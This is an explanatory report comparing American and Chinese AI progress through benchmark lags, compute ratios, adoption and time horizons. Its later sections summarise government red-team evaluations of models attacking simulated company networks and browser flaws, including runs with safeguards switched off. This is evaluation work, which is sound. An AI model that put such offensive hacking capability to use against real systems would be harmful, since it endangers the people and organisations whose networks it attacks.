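scaling01 blames the short lag on the Artificial Analysis index, about 1.5 months against 4.4 to 5.3 by Epoch's method, on the make-up of that index, in which tests of agents and short coding problems had 58% of the weight. On that view the index is a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability. Moonshot's own results pointed the same way as the index. On the 35 benchmarks it published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, though it beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

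The longer lag is based on a preliminary Epoch score for Kimi K3, which scaling01 estimated in two ways. Converting the model's Artificial Analysis score gave 158.3. Fitting ability directly to the available benchmark results gave 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, and scaling01 used this figure. It places Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex, released 5.3 months before it, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months before it. The two estimates differ by 2.8 points, or more than two months of progress at 14 points a year.

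Moonshot announced the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured its lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a newer scale built for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 reached 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. The lag would be 52 days if counted from the announcement. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had yet beaten K3.1 Pro's score. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release on the same index, about twice scaling01's figure from the older index but well below the figures from Epoch's method.

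In *Prediction*, a post on the AI company Doubleword's blog, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3. Dborin didn't trust the result, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

Raschka covers only open-weight models, which leaves out closed Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. If Qwen4-Max is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka's figures overstate China's lag. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, so China was about three months ahead in open-weight models.

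### Does one number describe a model?

Using a single score means assuming that models differ in one general ability. Ho and colleagues admit that this is "of course not the case" and defend the assumption as the simplest one to try first. Even so, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their statistical model accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in results. Their ability estimates also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

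Both figures cover models from very weak to very strong, and over such a wide range almost any sensible measure will put them in roughly the right order. Comparing countries means distinguishing between models released only a few months apart, and a model's particular strengths matter more in that comparison. When Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched its index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's command line. But it scored 34% on a test of scientific research in the same kind of environment, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

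The usual reply is to publish scores by field as well. Epoch has separate indexes for software and mathematics, and CAISI fits one for hacking. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026 on the hacking index and one from December 2025 on the overall index, so its lag was about four months in hacking and six months overall. Separate scores give a fuller picture, but somebody still has to decide which lag matters.

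### The tests and their weights

The October relaunch of the Artificial Analysis index shows how much the choice of tests can matter. A few days earlier, Franzen (2026) had reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the index. Artificial Analysis then removed three tests, added two and upgraded three others. Although the models hadn't changed, Kimi scored 46 and GPT-6 Astra 57 on the new version, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from three points to 12.

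CAISI weights each domain equally, which avoids some arbitrary choices but doesn't give each domain equal influence on the gap. If we average the nine scores from May using CAISI's weights, GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 83% to 63%. Hacking challenges account for 39% of that lead and abstract puzzles for 33%. Mathematics accounts for only 2%, because both models get nearly everything right. The hacking domain had just one benchmark, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the challenges. The table in CAISI's July report has no abstract puzzles. Dropping them from the May average would cut the American lead from 20 points to 17.

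Small differences in scores can also become large differences in months. GLM-5.2 scored about seven points higher than V4 Pro on the hacking challenges. On the other seven benchmarks used to test both models, their scores were within about two points of each other, and V4 Pro was ahead on two. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-5.

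In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used the Artificial Analysis index to estimate that V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind the frontier and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. CAISI's results put them about eight and six months behind, respectively, so the two methods rank the models in opposite order. Averages over many models also depend on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones.

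scaling01 prefers Epoch's index because the data, and not a person, decide how much each benchmark counts. This is a real advantage, but people still choose which benchmarks go in. If most of them tested coding, the "general" ability that the fit found would be mostly coding ability.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated models' abilities from benchmark scores, then re-estimated them without the benchmarks flagged for possible contamination. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them did. A lag counted from the nearest American model depends only on the ranking, so removing suspect benchmarks should affect it little. The gap between two trend lines, or a claim that one model has 14 times the odds of another, depends on the distances and is less secure.

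### A government judging its rival

CAISI also has a stake in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous.

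CAISI answers that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. This matters because DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. Committing in advance prevents CAISI from running 30 tests and publishing the ten that favor American models. But the set could still have favored American strengths from the start, and CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so outsiders can't check it.

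Still, some of CAISI's findings are unflattering to American companies. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Epoch, which isn't part of the government, also found an average lag of seven months, close to CAISI's eight. However, Google DeepMind funded the paper behind Epoch's index and employs some of the paper's authors. The two methods also share benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used entirely separate tests.

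### Do the tests work the same way for both countries?

Neither CAISI's evaluations nor Epoch's account of its method reports a test for differential item functioning between American and Chinese models. Ho and colleagues did a similar analysis by company, looking for benchmarks where a company's models did better or worse than their overall ability predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Two groups of models can therefore differ in ways a single score doesn't show. Both of these groups come from American companies, though Gemini's developer is also partly British.

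CAISI's May results allow a crude comparison by country, because GPT-5.4 mini's overall ability score of 749 is nearly the same as V4 Pro's. The two models tied on the hacking challenges and on FrontierScience, and were within three points on GPQA-Diamond and both software tests. V4 Pro led by three to seven points on the three maths tests, but these have between 30 and 58 problems, so each lead amounts to about two problems and is weak evidence of a Chinese strength in mathematics. GPT-5.4 mini is also a small model, and any real difference might have more to do with size than with country.

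A proper test would add a term to CAISI's equation for each task:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty + shift × C

C is 1 for Chinese models and 0 for American ones. A shift of zero means the task is equally hard for Chinese and American models of the same ability, and a negative shift means it is harder for the Chinese ones. Estimating the shifts would require task-by-task results from many models of similar strength from both countries, and the 35 models in CAISI's fit may be too few.

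Even then, the test would detect only tasks that are unusually hard for one side compared with the rest of the suite. If every task put Chinese models at the same disadvantage, for instance because all the instructions were in English, the disadvantage would appear as lower ability in the fit.

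## The case that model tests cannot measure a nation's advantage

Even if a test treated American and Chinese models equally, its score would measure only how well one copy of a model does one task at a time. Some commentators think national advantage lies instead in how much useful work a country gets out of AI. That depends on how many chips it has, how cheaply its models run, and how widely its companies, government and armed forces use them.

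JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* compares the United States and China on seven dimensions, only one of which is models and software. The bank considers hardware the clearest American advantage and energy a growing Chinese one. It describes "different theories of how AI competition is won", with the United States betting that the best models will bring lasting strategic advantage and China betting that adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more. If the Chinese theory is right, a test of models could rank the wrong country first.

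### Computing power

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its lead of several years in computing power rather than its lead of a few months in research. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much computing power as China.

Analysts can build such a ratio by estimating how many AI chips each company holds, converting the counts to equivalents of one standard chip and adding them up by country. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds the equivalent of about five million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and that the five largest American cloud companies together own over 70%.

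Other estimates are close to Parrack's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Dan Wang's November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, puts the ratio at roughly seven, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten.

Some of the spread may come from what analysts count. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It projects a sixfold or sevenfold gap in 2027 if controls don't tighten. Its scenarios for 2030 range from threefold to 17-fold, depending on American policy and how fast China can expand its own chip production. A nine-to-one lead could therefore shrink a lot within a few years.

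The gap in compute can be large even when the gap between the best models is small. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many products or experiment as freely. Even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. Wang's essay reports a lead of six to nine months in models and a sevenfold lead in compute.

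Parrack expects compute to turn into labor as models improve. A company with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers, and more experiments for them to learn from. But no single laboratory has the whole country's chips. Much of Google's compute, for example, is unavailable to its laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or uses it elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

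Parrack therefore uses a smaller ratio for research, about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. Because research is hard to split into parallel pieces, this might make the American laboratory only about 1.9 times as fast if both have equally capable models. Cotra's formula gives nearly the same figure, the square root of 3.5, if one laboratory has 3.5 times the experiment compute and the same labor. If AI did all the research, the extra chips would supply extra labor too, and the formula would give 3.5.

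For ordinary work the conversion is simpler, since a country with nine times the compute can run nine times as many copies of an equally good and equally efficient model. Parrack calls nine something of a floor. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it on research, while the United States has nine units. If one American laboratory matched China's research compute, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. If four American laboratories each used half a unit on research, the ratio would be 14.

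Parrack also considers the objection that China could pool its chips in one project. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, a project with every Chinese chip would have as much compute as an American laboratory with a ninth of the American total. That might be enough to match the leader in research, but China would have no chips left to run models for anyone else.

### Two countries with the same time horizon

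Imagine that countries A and B release equally good models on the same day. Both models have a 50% time horizon of eight hours, and each takes two hours to attempt an eight-hour task. A has enough chips to run 900,000 copies of its model at once, and B has enough to run 100,000.

Each copy runs around the clock, makes 12 attempts a day and succeeds at six. Each task would take a person a working day. B's copies complete 600,000 of these tasks a day, and A's complete 5.4 million.

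| Measure | Country A | Country B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 8 hours | 8 hours | How many copies can run, and at what cost |
| Lag between the models | None | None | The same |
| Relative compute | 9 | 1 | How good the models are and what people use them for |
| Eight-hour tasks completed per day | 5.4 million | 600,000 | Whether the tasks were worth doing |

An ability score drawn from many tests would be the same for both countries, because it also describes single runs. The last row comes closest to what a government would care about, but nobody measures it directly. It also makes both countries look better than they are, because it leaves out the work of finding which half of the attempts failed.

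A could use its extra copies to attempt harder tasks instead. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a task and each attempt is independent, nine attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help when a program can check the answers, as it can for much of software and mathematics, but they don't help with tasks the model always fails. GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours, so A might do no better than B on those tasks.

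### Cost, adoption and the other races

B could also catch up without getting more chips or a better model. The work a country gets from AI is roughly

compute × copies per unit of compute × share of copies doing useful work × success rate

So far only compute has differed between the two countries. Now suppose B's developers can run three times as many copies on each chip, and 90% of B's copies do useful work, compared with 30% of A's. The success rate is the same for both, so we can leave it out and multiply compute, copies per chip and the share of copies doing useful work. A gets 9 × 1 × 0.3 = 2.7 and B gets 1 × 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The two countries are now equal, although neither model's time horizon has changed.

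Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argues that Chinese developers are competing in much this way. *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) names the other races as efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into the physical world. Chan gave a fuller version of the argument to a House committee in April, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). He accepts that American models have a clear lead, including on long agentic tasks, and says the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and a race to artificial general intelligence mattered. But he thinks Chinese policymakers mostly want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services, which is the aim of the national AI Plus program.

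Chinese companies work hard on efficiency partly because they have less money and fewer chips. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Many Chinese models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, which reduces the computing needed. Moonshot also built Kimi K2 Thinking to work with four-bit numbers, which makes it much cheaper to deploy. METR's 54-minute time horizon for that model does not account for its lower deployment cost.

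Chinese models are not always cheaper than American ones. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire says Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes) for Kimi K3, which is more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models. Kimi K3 is also too large for an ordinary computer and needs advanced chips, almost all of which American firms make. scaling01 adds that it reasons less efficiently than American models. A model that needs twice as many tokens for a task costs twice as much at the same price per token, so a government comparing countries would need to know the cost of a completed task. CAISI's comparison of what DeepSeek V4 Pro and an American model cost on whole benchmarks is therefore more useful than a list of token prices.

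The evidence on adoption is mixed too. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, sees the cheap, open-weight models as part of a strategy to spread Chinese systems abroad. But American companies earn far more from their models, and downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company might download a model once and run it a million times, or download it repeatedly for tests and never deploy it.

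Counting chips doesn't show whose models are being used either. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services also give Chinese models a way to spread. An hour of computing on an American chip may therefore be spent running a Chinese model. That hour would count toward American capacity in Parrack's comparison and toward Chinese adoption in Chan's.

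In the physical world, China's strength is manufacturing. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it had built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target for a $138 billion national investment fund. Chan still regards Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving cars, and American companies as the best at building models for robots, but thinks they may struggle to match Chinese production. China also added over 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, while American AI companies warn of an energy shortage. Chips need electricity to run copies of a model, so a shortage could eventually reduce the benefit of the American lead in compute.

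Military use is harder to judge because armed forces rarely publish how many working AI systems they have. Chan says China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defense and attack, but that doesn't show how far they have succeeded.

### Release dates and unreleased models

Published comparisons also miss models that a country's companies have but haven't released. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before the company announced it in April. In forecasting how long China would need to match the model, scaling01 used the April date because the February version may have been different, and because nobody outside the companies knows when their other models became available internally. Using the February date would raise the forecast from 11 months to just over 12.

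For a backward-looking lag, what matters is how long each side kept its model before release:

lag in possession = lag in release + American delay − Chinese delay

The published lag is right if both companies wait equally long before releasing a model. If the American company waits six weeks and the Chinese one waits two, the published lag is about a month too short. scaling01 suspects an error in this direction because American companies do much more safety testing, which could add about a month to their wait.

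Companies may hold models back for longer than that. In July, scaling01 presumed that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training, and thought American companies were delaying their best models because the law on releasing models with dangerous abilities was uncertain. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index that month. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth behind newer American models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. If some of those models already existed in July, Kimi K3 was further behind at its launch than its rank suggested. OpenAI also cancelled a release in September, as Parrack notes, and an unreleased model doesn't count towards its country's frontier, however capable it is.

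We know much less about unreleased Chinese models. Chinese companies do show some models early, as DeepSeek did with V4 in April and Alibaba did with Qwen3.8-Max in July. A preview shows that a model existed by that date, but not how long the company had been using it or whether it had something stronger. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 before it posted the weights, so even its release has two possible dates. Chinese companies might hold models back for less time because they do less safety testing and want to catch up. They might also keep their strongest models for their own research or for the state. Without internal dates like the one for Mythos Preview, we can't estimate the Chinese delay or assume it is zero.

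### Why more copies may not be enough

People who give more weight to model quality can reply that some abilities act as thresholds. McGuire says open-weight models could pose significant risks once they can hack as well as Mythos Preview. A country without such a model may not be able to compensate by running more copies of a weaker one.

Suppose a cyberattack takes ten consecutive steps. A strong model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and a weaker one 60% of the time. The strong model completes the whole attack in 60% of runs and the weaker one in only 0.6%. Nine independent runs of the weaker model have about a 5% chance of producing at least one success, and an even chance requires about 115 runs. If the weaker model can never do one of the steps, it will fail however many times it is run.

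Parrack claims that nine times the compute would let the United States put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. Even if the defenders outnumbered the attackers, they could still miss a flaw that only a better model can find.

AI research might have a threshold too. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether the first country with models that build their successors without human help would gain a decisive lead, or whether the effects would build up gradually. Rhodium sees AI's role in research as a spectrum, since laboratories have used it for years to write code and make chips run more efficiently. Rhodium also says full automation is not yet possible. If progress stays gradual, compute should keep mattering at every stage. Anthropic ranks the intelligence of models first, but its favorable scenario for 2028 begins with the United States having defended its compute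 advantage.

Model quality is also easier to observe than a nation's use of AI. Outsiders can give two released models the same tasks, and anyone with enough chips can repeat a test of an open-weight model. Estimates of compute are rougher. Epoch AI's interval for Google's custom chips alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100 equivalents, even though Google is a public company. McGuire cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, which a count of chips inside China would miss. To estimate adoption, analysts depend on surveys such as the one described in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026). These are good reasons to trust a model's score more than an estimate of national use, but the score still doesn't measure national use.

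The available evidence suggests that model quality and the amount of compute both matter. In METR's pilot experiment, moving to a model released about four months later made people about 1.8 times as fast at one research task. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute would be 1.9 times as fast. The first figure comes from a single task and the second from a rough calculation, so the match may be a coincidence. A more direct test would be to give an older model nine times the computing budget and see which of a newer model's tasks it could then complete. A lead in models would matter most for the tasks it still failed.

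The United States now has both the better models and more compute, so the two arguments differ mostly on the size of its lead. If a Chinese company built the best model while the United States kept most of the chips, the United States would still be ahead by Parrack's argument, because it could run far more AI workers. China would be ahead by the threshold argument if its model could do something important that no American model could.

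## Whether software tasks stand for strategic capability

If one country's model had an important ability that no other model had, METR's scores would show it only if METR's tasks required it. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are relevant to AI research and hacking, the two abilities that the case for task duration relies on. But METR can use a task only if it is self-contained and a program can score it, and much of the work that matters in competition between states doesn't meet those conditions.

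### How the tasks differ from real work

METR gives test-takers everything they need to finish a task, so that a newcomer has a fair chance. Kwa and colleagues list several other differences from real work. No task involves cooperating or competing with other people or programs that make their own decisions. Few tasks require rationing a scarce resource or penalize a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same until the test-taker changes it. Breaking into a well-defended network differs from these tasks in nearly all of these ways, because the defenders react and one careless step can end the operation.

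To find out how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 features, including a changing environment, irreversible mistakes and an opponent who exploits weaknesses. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Among tasks of similar length, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. If this held at every score, a model with a 50% chance at a task of average messiness would have no chance at a task scoring 10. The relationship can't stay linear, but METR has no tasks that messy, so we don't know how models would perform on them. The effect may be exaggerated, since the researchers picked factors they expected to trouble current models.

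Models improved about as quickly on messy tasks as on clean ones. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This supports METR's growth trend, but Kwa and colleagues didn't test whether messiness lowers the success rates of American and Chinese models equally. If it does, the horizons overstate the length of real tasks that models can complete but still rank the models correctly.

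### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

Automatic scoring can also miss faults that a person would notice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per job. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, roughly what its one-hour time horizon would predict.

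METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found that the projects could not have accepted any of them as submitted. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation. Even the four that had passed the developers' tests needed an estimated 26 more minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the job had originally taken.

METR (2026) followed this up with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs that CAISI also uses. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, from five AI models, without knowing whether a model or a person had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. After this adjustment, the models' approval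 rates were still 24 percentage points below their automatic scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

METR doesn't conclude that models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually gets to revise. Better instructions might also fix many of the problems.

The study also found that models with similar automatic scores can differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 repairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse in style and in following the projects' standards. Both models are American, but an American and a Chinese model could differ in the same way, and a time horizon based on automatic scoring wouldn't show which one wrote more usable code.

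### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same basic calculation to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, contest maths and science questions fell between about 50 and 200 minutes, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system was doubling only about every 20 months.

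Many of these figures are rough because, where a benchmark published only overall scores, METR had to assume that success fell with task length as quickly as it does in its own suite. The spread is still too wide for that assumption to explain. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

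The method did not work for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline to a 50% success rate would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. That number would mean very little, because a question about a long video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer than one about a short video.

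METR used video length here because it couldn't find data on how long people take to answer. Human time might predict success better. In another benchmark, the price a client paid for a freelance software job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it either.

A country could be well ahead in analyzing video, which is useful for surveillance and drones, without anyone being able to express that lead as a time horizon.

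### A broad test of office work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested models on a far wider range of work. They took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, choosing ones where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. They turned these into about 12,000 examples, and five models from a pool of 41 answered each one. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, and 60% of answers scored 7 or more, meaning that a manager would accept them without edits.

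Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. When a task took people ten times as long, the models' log-odds of success fell by 0.27, enough to lower a 60% chance of success to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues repeated the calculation on METR's data and found a drop of 1.08, which would lower a 60% chance to 34%.

A slope as gentle as 0.27 makes a time horizon nearly meaningless. In its study of other fields, METR excluded benchmarks where, for most models, doubling a task's length divided the odds of success by less than 1.28. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, doubling the length divides the odds by about 1.08.

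The same difference in success rates can imply a small or a large difference in horizons, depending on the slope. If one model completes 57% of tasks of a certain length and another completes 50%, the better model's horizon would be about 1.3 times as long with the slope in the earlier example of METR's method (b = 0.7), and about 11 times as long with the slope that Mertens and colleagues found.

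Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates, which rose by eight to ten percentage points a year for the best models. At that pace, the best models of a country six months behind would complete four or five fewer tasks in every hundred. For ordinary office work, that gap might make little practical difference.

The drop for computing and mathematical jobs was 0.29, almost the same as for the whole sample, so software doesn't seem to be unusual. In about half of the job families, the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. They suspect that the kind of task explains the contrast with METR, whose tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, tend to have a definite right answer.

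The format may also matter. Each example had to fit into a single prompt, the models couldn't open files or use other software, and they had to answer in no more than 700 words. The study is therefore good evidence about written office work, but weaker evidence than METR's suite about long projects in hacking or AI research.

### How far behind China is in hacking

Software tasks do seem to be a fair guide to how quickly AI's hacking ability is growing. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that time horizons for cybersecurity tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI puts the doubling time implied by METR's software results at 4.2 months.

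The gap between countries is less consistent. CAISI's comparison of Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5 put Kimi 34 points behind on Cybench, 15 behind on another hacking test, seven behind on software repairs and only half a point behind on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The Cybench gap also depends on the choice of American model, since Anthropic's Opus 4 beat Kimi by only seven points.

The most detailed evidence comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and matched each to the closed American models that performed about as well.

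One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill. They ranged from tasks for people with a technical background but little security knowledge to tasks for experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other part used a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried the attack ten times, and AISI recorded how many steps it completed.

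| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | 4 months behind | 5 months behind |
| 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months behind | At least 7 months behind |

AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The upper figure may be too low for V4 Pro. It did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best American model for hacking when it came out. CAISI's overall lags, about six months for GLM-5.2 and eight for V4 Pro, are close to the network results.

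The longer lag on the longer task fits the idea that autonomous work separates countries more than isolated skills do. Clark's explanation in *Import AI 465* is that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalize less well than the best closed ones. AISI is more cautious, because it used only a few simulated networks and a model that stalls may lack either a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck.

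V4 Pro was also much cheaper to run. At list prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

The lags AISI reports apply to China as a whole only if no closed Chinese model was better at hacking than these two. They cover only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities.

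### Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra

Later in July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 on the same 32-step network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best American models had done so in six or seven.

Kimi K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

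These results were preliminary. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also has no active defenders, and its builders deliberately included a way through it.

A lag of a few months can correspond to a large difference in network scores. In earlier tests by AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and an early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Kimi K3 therefore performed slightly better than Opus 4.6, which was released about five months before it, and that gap is close to scaling01's estimate of Kimi K3's overall lag. But American models improved from 16 steps to 28.5 in those five months, which left Kimi K3 behind by more than a third of the network.

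By December, American models had moved well past this test. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that both OpenAI models took over its most difficult simulated network, which was hardened and had no deliberate way in, in every run they completed. The models had some help, since AISI had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave them extra access at the start. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

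A more finely graded test shows a large but less sudden improvement between the same two generations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that success on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category. An analyst comparing countries could therefore find a total or a moderate gap between two models, depending on whether the test gives credit for partial progress.

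### When a developer chooses a lower score

A model's hacking score can understate what its developer could have built. When Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

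Moonshot thus gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have made, and more than halved the model's odds of success on that test. If we used the 81% to date China's progress in hacking, we would mistake Moonshot's safety decision for a limit on its ability. The 90.5% is a better guide to what the company can do, though the 81% better reflects what someone who downloads the model can do with it straight away.

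Testers can't easily correct for a developer's choice to leave knowledge out of training. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the institutes turned off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but testers can't restore missing knowledge that way. Moonshot presumably could add it back, and a government that wanted the stronger version might need only the company's cooperation.

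The same problem would affect a time horizon, because METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks. A model that did worse on those tasks would get a shorter horizon, and nobody could tell from the number alone that the developer had intended the weaker performance.

### Which country the choice of tasks favors

Developers also make choices about what to improve, usually with customers in mind. Suppose that the work that matters to a country is half software and half everything else. Country A's models complete 70% of the software tasks and 40% of the others, while country B's complete 60% and 50%. Both complete 55% overall. On a test made up of 90% software tasks, A would score 67% and B 59%, so A would appear to have a lead of eight points. The general rule is

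error in A's lead = (software's share of the test − its true share) × (A's lead in software − A's lead elsewhere)

In the example, this is (0.9 − 0.5) × (10 − (−10)) = 8 points. A test dominated by software therefore favors the country whose models are relatively better at software, even if that country has no lead overall.

METR's use of software tasks may favor the United States if "advantage" means broad economic strength. According to Chan, Chinese policy puts manufacturing, health care and government services ahead of the race for general intelligence, and METR's suite covers none of these. METR also mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. The best models are American, so the tasks may lean towards work that American companies are already close to automating. METR acknowledges that developers can train models on almost any kind of task that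 a program can score, which makes such tasks easier for models than the real work they represent.

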